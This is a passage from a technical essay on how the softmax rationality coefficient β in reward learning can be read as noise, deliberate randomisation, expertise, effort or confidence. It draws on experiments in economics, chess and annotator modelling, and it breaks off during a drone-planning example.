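All of this assumes that people don't change their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, tested the assumption with 80 students in Los Angeles. The students first answered ten questions about lotteries three times each, with other questions in between and no warning of the repeats. Later they answered seven of the questions three times in a row, and the experimenters told them so in advance. A student who had just worked out her answer could give it again.

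In the first part, 90% of the students changed at least one answer, and in the second part 71% still did. The experimenters paid for only one randomly selected answer, so the students couldn't spread their risk by collecting several prizes. Each question also appeared once with the extra option of paying 5 cents to have a computer flip a coin between the two lotteries. Twenty-nine percent of the students chose this option at least once.

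The researchers could classify the explanations of 52 students who varied their answers to consecutive repeats. Of these, 41 said they did so deliberately, most often to hedge or diversify. Six said they had changed their minds, one was indifferent, and none reported a mistake.

Under standard expected utility theory, a person has no reason to pay for a coin flip between two lotteries, because the flip is worth the average of the two and so can't be worth more than the better one. Agranov and Ortoleva use a model in which a person has several attitudes to risk and values each option at the lowest value it has under any of them. Suppose lottery A is worth €10 and lottery B €4 under one attitude, and the reverse under another. The person then values each lottery at €4. A coin flip between them is worth about €7 under both attitudes, so the person prefers the flip to either lottery.

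β doesn't measure error for a person who mixes her choices on purpose. If she picks A two times out of three, a learner using the softmax rule will infer that she prefers A and makes a mistake a third of the time. If it then gives her A every time, she loses the mixture she wanted.

Defenders of the noise reading can reply that the softmax rule treats every choice as a fresh random draw, so answers should vary on consecutive repeats too. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test is decisive only if the noise stays the same across consecutive repeats. But fresh noise has no obvious source, because the students probably weren't valuing the lotteries again. On the hard questions, where neither lottery was clearly better, they took a median of 7 seconds to answer the first time and 2 seconds for each repeat. They answered repeats just as quickly when one option was plainly better.

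The remaining possibility is noise in carrying out the choice. Such noise should have affected the easy questions too, but nobody switched between a sure 98 tokens and a sure 103. On one hard question, 45% of the students changed their answers even though the expected values differed by slightly more, 5.5 tokens.

Raising the stakes did not remove the variation either. The researchers put the same hard question to 26 students at another university for ten times as much money, and 13 of them varied their answers over three consecutive repeats. If reward is proportional to money and β is fixed, the softmax rule predicts that the log-odds should be ten times as large and the variation should almost vanish. The sample was small, but it showed no sign of such a large drop, so the rule can fit the result only if β falls as the amounts grow.

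A rough calculation suggests that the coin flips were not errors, even though a softmax chooser will sometimes pick any option on the screen. If all the students were as noisy as the 45% figure implies, each would pick the coin on more than a fifth of the hard questions. Well over half would then pick it at least once in four questions, but only 24% did. Students who took the coin on a question were also more likely to vary their answers to it, which fits a deliberate wish to mix.

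The noise interpretation does fit some of the students. About 23% varied their answers only when the repeated questions were far apart, as they would if each new evaluation brought new noise. The reasons people gave are also weaker evidence than their choices, because people can invent explanations after choosing.

Some people also vary their answers when the options aren't gambles, even though hedging may make less sense there. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked people to choose between payments on different dates, 34% varied their answers over three consecutive repeats, and 42% did so when dividing money among three people. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) surveys further studies that found a desire to randomise in several kinds of choice.

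*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) replicated the persistent variation in lottery choices and found that it was related to conflicts between salient features of the lotteries, such as the probabilities of extreme outcomes. Neither task difficulty nor cognitive load explained it. Someone comparing two chatbot replies may have less reason to hedge than someone choosing between lotteries, but a learner can't infer from her choices alone whether she is hedging.

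### What the learner has to assume

A learner that adopts the noise reading usually assumes that errors are independent from one choice to the next. With β = 1 and the two one-unit hypotheses from before, each morning that the tea drinker picks tea raises the odds that she prefers it by a factor of 2.7, so five mornings raise them by a factor of 148. If a single error affected all five mornings, the five choices would give only as much evidence as one, a factor of 2.7.

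Researchers have found that human noise persists over time. Sanborn and colleagues describe an experiment in which people tried to press a key every three seconds. Their errors were correlated over long stretches. Most changes from one interval to the next were small, but a few were far larger than a bell curve would predict, and large changes tended to follow other large changes.

Sanborn and colleagues suggest that the mind explores possibilities one at a time, usually by slightly altering the last one, so successive judgments resemble each other. Most of the evidence comes from numerical estimates, because researchers can learn little about the shape of the noise from choices between two options. We therefore can't be sure how strongly an annotator's errors are correlated across comparisons.

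The learner also assumes that, despite errors, a person picks the better option more than half the time. Noise early in the decision process can make this assumption false. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) models people who perceive amounts of money and probabilities imprecisely and make the best decision they can from these impressions. When an amount or probability seems unusually large, such a person should adjust their estimate towards more typical values, because part of its apparent size is probably noise.

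Suppose she chooses between a sure £10 and an even chance of £24, wants only to maximise her expected winnings, and usually deals with amounts around £10. She may perceive the £10 about correctly but treat the £24, on average, as about £19. The gamble then seems worth £9.50 instead of £12, and she takes the sure £10 more than half the time.

Khaw and colleagues tested the model by repeatedly asking people how much they would pay for various lotteries. People's offers fell relative to a lottery's expected value as the possible gain grew. A model with separate noise in the amounts and the probabilities fitted the offers much better than a model with noise only in the final expected value. The softmax rule's assumption is closer to the second model.

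Random noise in perception can thus produce errors in a consistent direction, which more data will not correct. If the woman takes the sure £10 in 60% of her choices, a learner using the softmax rule will become more and more certain that she prefers it.

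## Expertise: the coefficient as a measure of skill

If random error explains why people pick worse options, people who make fewer errors should have a higher β. Many researchers go further and treat β as a measure of skill. On this reading, a learner that collects answers from many people should estimate a β for each person and give more weight to answers from the more skilled.

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) defines expertise as a person's ability to judge options reliably according to her own preferences. This differs from the everyday meaning, since a novice who likes sweet wine and always picks the sweeter of two bottles counts as more expert than a sommelier who looks for balance but sometimes misjudges it. The definition suits a learner meant to infer what people prefer, because it sets no outside standard for what they should prefer.

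### Skill that depends on the question

A single β per person is too crude for most kinds of skill. A doctor may judge medical advice reliably and legal advice badly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman therefore make β a function of the question:

log [P(A) / P(B)] = β(A, B) × (r(A) − r(B))

A test of the idea used four synthetic teachers who compared clips of simulated robots. Each teacher's β was highest for questions in its own speciality and fell towards zero elsewhere. When a randomly chosen teacher answered each question, a robot learning to walk earned an average final reward of 259. When the algorithm sent each question to the teacher with the highest β, the robot earned 890. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, the reward rose from 396 to 756. That gain is less certain because there were only five runs per method, and their results had a standard deviation of more than 300.

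Some questions compare a clip from one speciality with a clip from another, and no teacher answers those well. Asking only about similar clips avoided such questions and raised the walking reward further, to 950. But it lowered the balancing reward to 580, possibly because comparisons of similar clips gave the learner too little information.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave the algorithm the β values, which they acknowledge would be impossible with real people. Their results indicate how much a learner could gain from knowing who is good at what, but not whether it could infer this itself.

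A learner can infer only the product of β and the reward difference from a person's choices. If β can take any positive value on any question, her answers show how she ranks the options but not how far apart their rewards are. To learn more, the learner has to restrict β, for example by assuming that it stays the same within a subject.

### When a less skilled teacher is more useful

Even a learner that knows everyone's β should not always ask the most skilled person. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, point out that someone who never makes mistakes reveals which option is better but not by how much. Occasional mistakes reveal the size of the difference, because people make them more often when the options are close in value.

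*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023; final version 2026) gives an example in which the size of the difference in value between options matters. A program recommends conferences to a PhD student and can ask professors which of two kinds of paper is more relevant to her. Application papers are worth 8 points, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory papers, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmark papers, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6, the three kinds would still rank in the same order, but the second conference would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0.

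The program therefore has to infer whether application papers beat benchmark papers by 3 points or by 1. The table shows how professors with different β values would answer. The last column gives roughly how many answers the program needs before the odds are ten to one in favour of the true value, 8, over 6.

| Professor's β | Picks application papers if they are worth 8 | Picks them if they are worth 6 | Answers needed |
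|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 50.2% | 46,000 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 62% | 26 |
| 1 | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 99.3% | 340 |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | no realistic number |

In the original example, one professor has a β of 0.01 and another has a β of 50. Freedman and colleagues correctly note that the noisier professor can be more informative, but she would have to answer tens of thousands of questions. The most useful professor here would make some mistakes, but not so many that her answers were close to coin flips.

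Barnett and colleagues tested a learner that selected the teacher expected to reduce its error most. Its task was to learn what people look for in restaurants, and it could choose from 21 simulated teachers with β values from 0 to 4. It learned more accurately than a learner that always queried the teacher with the highest β. It tended to start with high-β teachers, who quickly showed which features were good, and then move to lower-β teachers to learn how much each feature mattered.

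The advantage of a noisy teacher depends on the program knowing her β in advance. Otherwise, it can't tell whether she makes few mistakes because her β is high or because the difference in value between the options is large.

### Estimating skill from other people's answers

A learner that isn't told anyone's β can estimate it by comparing people's answers. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) estimates the reward function and everyone's β together. If everyone shares the same reward function, their choices determine the ratios between their β values, as they did for the two annotators.

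Researchers working on language models have developed similar methods. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates a reliability for each of the 227 crowdworkers in the MultiPref dataset. Most scored close to fully reliable, but some scored much lower under a range of starting assumptions. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how often each annotator gives each possible label for each possible true preference, so it can represent a bias towards one label as well as random error. The method explicitly assumes that a true preference exists behind the conflicting labels.

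*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) allows β to be negative. Someone with a β of −1 picks the worse option as reliably as someone with a β of 1 picks the better one, so her answers are just as informative once the learner reverses them.

This creates a new ambiguity, because multiplying every reward and every β by −1 leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. We therefore cannot tell from the data which of two opposed groups is choosing the better options. The method treats the majority's choices as the better ones. In simulations, it found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable people and one who answered in reverse, but in no runs with one reliable person and three who answered in reverse.

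A high β in such a method therefore means agreement with most other people, which is a poor measure of skill if people want different things. Suppose three annotators prefer short replies and a fourth, who is just as careful, prefers detailed ones. The learner will give the fourth a negative β and count each of her votes for a detailed reply as a vote for a short one. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could also correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, in which case the learner would consult some groups too rarely.

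Defenders of the skill reading can reply that the learner should compare each person with herself. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the wording or the order of the options changes. It attributes variation from inconsistent answers to the way people were asked, and variation among consistent people to real differences in preference. The fourth annotator would pass these tests, so the learner would treat her as having different tastes, which a later section discusses, rather than as lacking skill.

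But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. An annotator who wants accurate replies but always picks the longer one, because she takes length as a sign of care, would also pass a consistency test. By Daniels-Koch and Freedman's definition she is a poor judge, since she often fails to pick the reply she prefers. Yet her choices are the same as those of an expert who prefers long replies. The learner could tell the two apart if it were given questions with known right answers and the information that she is trying to be right.

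### Skill in chess

Chess meets both conditions. Players want to win, and computer programs, which play far better than any human, can estimate how good each move is. Chess also has a separate measure of skill, the Elo rating, which depends on the results of a player's games and not on the quality of individual moves.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, used a program's evaluations as the reward. They collected games between players with similar ratings, from 1600 (a club player) to 2700 (among the world's best), and fitted a model of move choice to each level. Their formula differs from the softmax rule and has two parameters for skill:

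log P(move) = exp((d / s)^c) × log P(best move)

Here d is how much worse the move is than the best one, adjusted for how far ahead or behind the player is. The parameter s, called sensitivity, is smaller for players who are better at telling good moves from slightly worse ones, so 1/s plays a role similar to β. The parameter c, called consistency, governs how well the player avoids large mistakes.

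Regan and Haworth found that the fitted models corresponded smoothly to Elo ratings, and that stronger players tended to have a smaller s and a larger c. This is good evidence that a number estimated from choices alone can measure skill, at least when the learner knows the reward.

The evidence is less favourable to the softmax rule itself. *London Calling* (Regan, 2018) applies the rule, with a single coefficient, to 10,289 positions from a tournament held in 1883. Regan set the coefficient so that the model predicted the right share of best moves, 47.3%. The model then predicted that the players' mistakes would add up to a loss of 1,493 pawns, but the actual loss was 2,780. It also predicted that they would play the second-best move 13.8% of the time, but they did so 16.9% of the time.

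The model would need a lower coefficient to match the total loss, but it would then predict too few best moves. So the players' apparent skill depends on which of their errors an analyst uses to measure it. Adding the second parameter to the softmax rule corrected the total loss but made the predicted rate of second-best moves less accurate, at 10.9%. The formula above predicted 17.4%, which was much closer, and did well on most other checks, although it predicted about twice as many blunders of four pawns or more as the players made.

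The reward scale complicates even this reading of β. *Sliding Scale Problems* (2018) notes that an extra pawn matters little to a beginner but may decide the game for a world champion. If players care about winning, giving up a pawn hurts a beginner's chances less than a champion's. When reward is measured in pawns, the beginner's low β may therefore partly reflect how little a pawn matters to her.

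Players' choices also depend on how hard a move is to judge. Salant and Spenkuch (2025), in *Complexity and Satisficing*, studied hundreds of millions of chess moves and found that players choose the best move less often when it is complex, but choose inferior moves more often when those are complex. An earlier version of their work, *Complexity and Choice* (2022), found that complexity does less harm when players are more skilled or have more time.

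A model with one β per player can't reproduce this pattern, because the softmax rule gives two moves of equal value the same probability even if one is harder to judge. Salant and Spenkuch explain the pattern with a model in which a player misjudges complex moves and settles for a move that seems good enough instead of comparing them all.

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace β with an estimate of how far a person thinks ahead. They first simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead as they found their way through mazes. A softmax model assigned all five much the same β, although they differed greatly in how well they could plan. The new model recovered their planning depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their moves, compared with 20% for the softmax model. However, the comparison favoured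 the new model because the simulated agents chose their moves exactly as it assumes.

Jacob and colleagues then applied their model to human chess games. The estimated amount of planning rose with a player's Elo rating, as a measure of skill should. But it also rose when the opponent was stronger and when the players had more time. Facing a better opponent doesn't make someone more skilled, so the estimate partly reflects effort, which incentives can change. The model correctly predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the 43.8% predicted by a model that kept the amount of search fixed and varied how it explored.

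### Does β follow a person from task to task?

If β measured a general ability, someone with a high β in one task should also have a high β in others. Some causes of error, such as carelessness, may well affect a person across tasks, but specialised knowledge is less likely to transfer. Daniels-Koch and Freedman cite an earlier project that trained people as specialists in judging summaries of either Reddit posts or CNN articles.

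β therefore plausibly reflects both the person and the task. If so, a learner could use someone's performance on one task as a first guess about how she compares with other people on the next. It couldn't reuse the value of β itself, since the two tasks may measure reward in different units.

### Noise that looks like a preference

Differences in skill can also distort a learner's inferences about what people want. For example, random choices can make someone look more or less averse to risk than she is.

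Researchers often measure risk aversion with a list of choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, in which the riskier one improves with each row. The more often someone picks the safer lottery, the more risk-averse she appears. Suppose a list has ten rows, and a careful, risk-neutral person would pick the safer lottery in three of them. An equally risk-neutral person who answers at random on 40% of the rows will pick it 3.8 times on average, so she will look more risk-averse than she is. If the list were designed so that the careful person picked the safer lottery seven times, the careless one would pick it 6.2 times on average and look less risk-averse than she is.

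If people of lower cognitive ability answer at random more often, they will appear more risk-averse than others on the first list and less risk-averse on the second, even if everyone has the same taste for risk. A researcher who used only one list could mistake a difference in noise for a difference in preferences.

A learner that assumes one β for everyone can make the same mistake. It can address this by estimating each person's β along with her preferences, since a careless person will also pick the safer lottery in rows where the riskier one is clearly better. *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward Preferences From Human Demonstrations* (2020) supports this approach with simulated people. When the learner assumed that an unskilled demonstrator was highly skilled, it estimated her preferences less accurately.

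The remedy works only if the questions can reveal both kinds of error. Suppose every question offers a choice between a sure payment and a gamble that is slightly better for a risk-neutral person. Whenever such a person makes a random mistake, she chooses the sure payment. If someone picks the sure payment 27% of the time, she may be risk-neutral and careless, or she may be more careful but mildly averse to risk, which makes the two options closer in value to her. More questions of the same kind won't show which explanation is right.

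## Effort: the coefficient as the price of thinking

A person who answers carelessly may be able to choose well. Reading two long replies closely takes time and attention, and if little depends on which one she picks, it may be sensible to skim them and risk picking the worse one. On this interpretation, β reflects how much effort it takes her to find out which option is better, and the more effort it takes, the lower her β. The effort required can change from one hour to the next, so the same person should choose more reliably when she has more time, more at stake or fewer distractions.

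### Settling for good enough

Jeon and colleagues connect β to Herbert Simon's idea that people often satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. In their version, a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε, and β falls as ε grows. When two options differ by one unit of reward, an average shortfall of 0.12 corresponds to β = 2 and 0.27 to β = 1. At a shortfall of 0.5, the person is choosing at random, so β = 0.

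But a constant standard of "good enough" does not produce a constant β. Suppose the options differ by 10 units and she still accepts an average shortfall of 0.27. She can then pick the worse one only 2.7% of the time, which gives a β of 0.36. A learner that had estimated β = 1 from the first kind of question would predict an error rate of only 0.005% on the second.

The coefficient is also an unreliable measure of effort, because noise in a person's thinking could produce the same shortfall even if she were trying as hard as she could. And a person who satisfices in the everyday sense does not follow the softmax rule. If she views flats one at a time and takes the first that meets her requirements, her choice among the acceptable flats depends on the order she sees them in. A learner using the softmax rule would wrongly attribute the effect of that order to her preferences.

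Jeon and colleagues score each choice only by the reward of the robot behaviour it leads to. They note that their model could be extended to people who also weigh their own effort, which may matter most when someone can choose how to give feedback. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have guided its arm to a better position may think stopping is best, or may want to avoid the effort of moving a heavy arm.

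### Paying for information

Economists have a more exact theory of effort, called rational inattention. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, model a person who doesn't know what her options are worth but can find out, at a price. She decides how much to learn and about what, and then takes the option that looks best. The cost is λ times the expected reduction in her uncertainty, which is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions she would have to ask. If nothing distinguishes the options before she starts, her choices follow the softmax rule exactly, with

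β = 1 / λ

Settling a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely subtracts 0.69 units from her reward at β = 1 and 0.35 units at β = 2. β still depends on the reward scale, because λ is measured in units of reward.

Often some options do look better than others from the start. The rule then becomes

P(A) = P₀(A) × exp(r(A) / λ) / [sum of P₀ × exp(r / λ) over every option]

where P₀(A) is how often she picks A on average, over all the situations she thinks she might be in. It depends on her expectations and on λ, but not on what A is worth this time. Her choices therefore lean towards options that usually turn out well, and the lean grows as information becomes more expensive.

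Suppose a woman buys lunch from either her office canteen or a food truck whose menu changes daily. She knows from experience that the canteen is better by one unit on 80% of days and the truck is better by one unit on the rest. Checking the menu takes attention, and the coefficient on attention, λ, is 0.5. Under the theory, P₀ for the canteen is then 89%, and she still goes there 53% of the time on days when the truck is better.

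A learner that is given both menus and applies the softmax rule with the correct β of 2 will infer that she slightly prefers the canteen even on those days. On the other days, when she goes to the canteen 98% of the time, it will infer that the canteen is better by about two units instead of one. It overrates the canteen by 1.07 units every day because it counts her habit as part of her taste, so if it ordered for her, it would never order from the truck.

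Her habit depends on how much effort it takes to check the menu. If the truck posted its menu where she could see it from her desk, and λ fell to 0.2, she would go to the canteen on only 3% of the days when the truck was better. At any λ above 0.72, she would never check the menu and would eat at the canteen every day. To separate habit from taste, a learner therefore needs information about what she expected before she looked, or about her choices under different expectations.

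The theory also differs from the softmax rule in how it predicts people will treat similar options. In Pitis's example of ten paraphrases and one distinct response, the softmax rule gives the distinct one only a 9% probability. Matějka and McKay prove that a rationally inattentive person treats options she knows are duplicates as a single option. If she had no reason to expect either answer to be better, she would pick the distinct response half the time.

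A new option can even make someone more likely to choose an old one, which is impossible under the softmax rule or any other model that gives each option a random utility. Imagine a traveller in a region where it rarely snows. The train is always worth half a unit, while skis are worth one unit in snow and nothing otherwise, so she takes the train without checking the weather. Then someone offers her a motorbike, which is excellent on a clear road and disastrous in snow. Now she has a reason to check the forecast, and if it shows snow, she may well ski. Matějka and McKay prove that this can happen with payoffs of this form.

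### Predictions about the same person

Raising the stakes is only an indirect test of whether people make fewer mistakes because they put in more effort. Multiplying every reward by 10 has the same effect on a rationally inattentive person's choices as dividing the price of information by 10. She learns more because more depends on the choice, so she makes fewer mistakes. But a person whose judgments contain a fixed amount of noise also makes fewer mistakes when the difference in rewards is larger, and the two theories predict the same error rate.

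The table compares four assumptions about someone who picks the worse of two options 27% of the time when the options differ by one unit. The last row uses another version of rational inattention, in which a person has a fixed amount of attention for each choice.

| What stays constant | Errors at a difference of 1 | Errors at a difference of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the chooser (β = 1) | 27% | 0.005% |
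| Price of information (λ = 1) | 27% | 0.005% |
| Acceptable average shortfall (0.27) | 27% | 2.7% |
| Amount of attention | 27% | 27% |

The second row differs from the first in how hard the person works. If she knows that one option is better and only has to find out which, she gathers about six times as much information at the higher stakes. An experimenter can look for signs of this extra effort, such as longer response times.

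Time pressure and distraction are better for telling the theories apart. A deadline or a second task doesn't change the difference in reward between the options, so a model with one β per person predicts that a person's choices won't change. If β instead depends on how hard it is to think, it should fall under either condition, making choices more random.

### Distraction and time pressure

Some experiments have found such a fall. *Improving Parameter Recovery in Computational Models* (Guo, Roelofs and Figner, 2025) cites two studies of choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. Extra mental load mainly changed how consistently people chose, which the models express as an inverse temperature. It had less effect on the discount rate, which measures how strongly people prefer earlier payment.

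One of the two studies also covered risky choices and strategic games. Each participant chose both with and without a demanding memory task, which involved comparing each item in a sequence with one seen several steps earlier. In all three kinds of choice, the memory task mostly made people less consistent and had little effect on their apparent preferences. Since the experimenters compared each person with themselves, differences in skill between people can't explain the result.

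But a lower estimate of β needn't mean that people chose less carefully throughout. Guo and colleagues simulated choosers with known parameters and replaced some of their choices with stray ones. Even a small share of stray choices distorted the estimates, especially the inverse temperature. When 5% of choices were stray, a study could miss a real difference between two conditions. A lower estimate under load might therefore come from a person who chose normally on most questions and lapsed only on the few where the memory task took all her attention.

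Drichoutis and Nayga (2018), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, found no loss of consistency. They asked 178 students in Athens to hold a number in mind during each task and rewarded them for remembering it. The number had eight digits for 87 students and one digit for the other 91. In each of the 60 rounds of the main task, students divided points between two accounts, knowing that a coin flip would decide which account paid out. The exchange rate between the accounts varied, so the researchers could check whether a student's choices were consistent with maximising a single utility function. The test was strict enough that only two of 50,000 simulated people who chose at random came within the usual margin for passing.

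The longer number made students worse at reasoning tasks, so the load was real. It did not make their allocations less consistent or change their attitude to risk, although the sample was large enough to detect small effects. Drichoutis and Nayga also describe an experiment by Castillo and colleagues, who tested morning people and evening people at the wrong time of day for them. Those participants were sleepier, but their allocations were as consistent as the other participants'.

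Dividing points between two accounts may have left these students enough attention to choose as they normally would. If so, load may lower β only on tasks that need the attention it takes away. Another possible explanation is that people under load switch to a simple rule, such as always putting the same number of points in each account, which is perfectly consistent and needs hardly any thought. This seems less likely, because that rule also makes a person look very averse to risk, so if many students had adopted it, the researchers should have seen a change in measured risk attitudes.

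Time pressure seems to be a less reliable way to induce cognitive load than some memory tasks. In *On the consistency of cognitive load*, Deck, Jahedi and Sheremeta (2021) tested every participant under time pressure, under three kinds of memory load and with no load. According to Drichoutis and Nayga, who cite an earlier version of the paper, memorising numbers and recalling sounds were the most reliable of the four ways of inducing load. A null result under a deadline may therefore mean only that the deadline did not tax people enough.

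Even a clear effect of load on consistency would not fully settle whether β reflects effort. A meta-analysis, *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022), reports the same pattern for lasting differences between people, with lower cognitive ability linked to more errors but not to a different taste for risk. A change in β without a change in preference can therefore come from either ability or effort. And when load does lower a person's β, she may have decided that thinking was no longer worth the effort, or she may have had no attention left.

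### Higher stakes

People can decide to work harder when more money is at stake, so experiments that vary the stakes test more directly whether the coefficient is the price of thinking. One early test used two-player games. In a logit equilibrium, each player follows the softmax rule and correctly anticipates how often the other will choose each action. Multiplying all the payoffs should then change behaviour, even though it doesn't change the standard Nash equilibrium, in which nobody makes mistakes.

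For example, suppose two players each press a left or a right button. The first wins 9 points if both press left and 1 point if both press right, and the second wins 1 point if they press different buttons. In the Nash equilibrium, the first player presses left half the time, whatever a point is worth. In the logit equilibrium with β = 1, she presses left 89% of the time, but only 61% if all the payoffs are ten times as large.

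In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999) looked for changes of this kind in a set of two-player games and found "little support" for them. A version of the model that allowed for differences between players fitted significantly better. The test is somewhat indirect, because each player's best action depends on what the other does, so a wrong assumption about one player would spoil the prediction for both.

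Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, removed this complication by using questions with one right answer. They recruited 1,236 students in Nairobi and randomly offered them a bonus of $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus exceeded the median participant's monthly income. One task used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, one puzzle asked for the price of a ball if a bat and the ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. The right answer is 5 shillings, and the tempting one is 10. Another task asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given that the disease is rare. A third asked which cards to turn over to check a rule.

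The students did try harder for the larger bonus, taking 39% longer on average. The table shows how often they were right and the largest improvement the 95% confidence intervals allow.

| Task | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting answer | 38% | 48% | 18 points |
| Rare disease, in percentages | 11% | 8% | 4 points |
| Rare disease, in counts of people | 25% | 33% | 18 points |
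| Card rule, abstract | 19% | 14% | 3 points |
| Card rule, checking ages in a bar | 59% | 62% | 14 points |

Only the gain on the puzzles was statistically significant. In another task, random numbers influenced the students' estimates as much with the large bonus as with the small one. Sixty-eight researchers and students who forecast the results had expected performance to improve by about a quarter.

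These gains are tiny compared with what a fixed β predicts. If a $1.30 bonus raised someone's chance of a right answer from 50% to 51%, the softmax rule would predict a 98% chance for a $130 bonus, assuming that reward is proportional to money. The actual relationship is surely weaker, because the second hundred dollars is worth less than the first and because people like to be right even without pay. But for the bonus to make so little difference under a fixed β, the students would have to care far more about being right than about a month's income.

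A constant price of information fails for the same reason. Enke and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on the idea that people are biased because they sensibly save effort. Within each bonus level, spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. They suggest that people need the right way of looking at such problems, and that extra time doesn't easily provide it. The puzzles are an exception, but they fit this explanation because a student who doubts the tempting answer can check it with simple arithmetic.

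Defenders of rational inattention can drop the assumption that each unit of information costs the same. Matějka and McKay point out that their formula still holds if λ is the cost of the last piece of information the person acquires, which may rise steeply as she learns more. If this cost rises in proportion to the stakes, her error rate stays the same, as in the last row of the earlier table. But β then falls by a factor of 100 when the bonus grows by the same factor, so an estimate from one level of stakes cannot predict her choices at another. A model with a fixed limit on attention has a further problem, because the students spent more time when the bonus was larger.

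The same difficulty arose with the students who kept varying their answers about lotteries even when the prizes were ten times as large. They may have been varying their answers on purpose, though, in which case more thought would not have stopped them.

The weak effect of stakes is a problem for a learner that treats many errors as a sign that a person cares little about the answer. That inference would be reasonable if the price of thinking were constant. But in Nairobi, about nine in ten answers to the harder version of the mammogram question were wrong even when the bonus exceeded a month's income. A learner that attributed those errors to indifference would badly underestimate how much the students wanted to be right.

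## Confidence: the chooser's certainty and the learner's trust in its model

The Nairobi students who got the mammogram question wrong may have been guessing or may have been sure of their answers. Their choices don't show which, but an experimenter can ask them. If people choose more consistently when they feel sure, a learner could assign a high β to the answers they feel sure of and a low β to the others.

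In this proposal, β represents the chooser's confidence. Some roboticists instead use it to represent the learner's confidence in its own model of a person. The two can differ completely. A woman who steps around spilled coffee is sure of her choice, but a robot that can't see the coffee has little reason to trust its predictions of where she will go next.

### How sure the chooser is

*Cognitive Uncertainty* (Enke and Graeber, 2023) describes online experiments in which more than 3,000 people valued lotteries, updated beliefs from evidence or forecast economic variables, and also reported how sure they were of their answers. For example, after stating what a lottery was worth to them, participants reported how certain they were, in percent, that its true value to them lay within a $1 window around that figure. People reported some doubt in more than 80% of their lottery decisions and more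 than 90% of the belief-updating tasks.

These reports are relevant to β because people who expressed more doubt also varied their answers more when they faced the same problem again. The wording of the question also gives β a unit, which choices alone do not. Suppose the window extends 50 cents each way and a person's doubt has the logistic shape that the softmax rule implies for two options. If she is 50% certain, her β is 2.2 per dollar, and she will choose the lottery 90% of the time over a sure sum that is worth one dollar less to her. If she is 90% certain, her β is 5.9 per dollar, and she will choose the lottery 99.7% of the time. Asking only how sure she is that A is better than B would reveal at most the product of β and the reward difference, as choices do.

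Doubt also affected people's average answers. The more doubt they reported, the less their valuations depended on the chance of winning, so they tended to overvalue long shots and undervalue near-certain prizes. When people reported no doubt, the median valuation showed almost none of this distortion. Both the doubt and the distortion grew when the researchers made the problems harder, for instance by writing probabilities as algebraic expressions. A lower β can represent the extra variation in people's answers, but not their shift towards the middle.

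People can feel sure and still be wrong, because they can only report the noise they are aware of. In the bat-and-ball puzzle, a student who answers 10 shillings may not notice that the two prices then add up to 120. She would have no reason to doubt her answer and would probably give it again. Enke and Graeber point out that most models in behavioural economics describe people who make systematic mistakes without worrying that they might be wrong.

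A learner that sets β from reported certainty would give such mistakes the most weight. The reports are still useful, since greater certainty was associated with less distortion in the lottery tasks. But the learner would have to check, for each kind of question, whether people who feel sure are usually right.

### From confidence in the expert to confidence in the model

Ramachandran and Amir use α to represent the learner's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well, not in the learner's own model. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise her total reward, so if none of the reward functions under consideration fits her actions, the learner can only conclude that she chose badly.

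Even their own tests fit this interpretation only loosely. One of the simulated experts planned slightly too few steps ahead for the task. It made no random errors, so a low α would mean that its choices were a poor guide to the reward, not that they were erratic.

A single β also cannot properly express doubt about someone's ability. Suppose a learner thinks that an expert's β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. It should expect her to take the better option 81% of the time when the reward difference is one unit, and 91% of the time when it is three. A softmax chooser with one fixed β could not match both rates, because the first requires a β of 1.4 and the second a β of 0.8. To represent its doubt correctly, the learner has to keep a probability distribution over β.

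Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, keep such a distribution but change what β refers to. They call it "model confidence" and explicitly decline to treat it as a measure of how rational the person is. In their system, a low β means that the robot's model explains the person's movement poorly, possibly because she is acting sensibly on something the model leaves out.

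### Updating β as a person walks

The robot is a quadcopter, a small drone that has to cross a room without hitting a woman walking there. It assumes she is heading for a known goal by the shortest route. The value of each possible step is minus the total distance she would have to walk to the goal if she took it, including the step itself.

The robot starts with a probability for each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each time it observes a movement, it updates these probabilities with Bayes' theorem, multiplying each by the chance of that movement under that β and rescaling them to sum to one.

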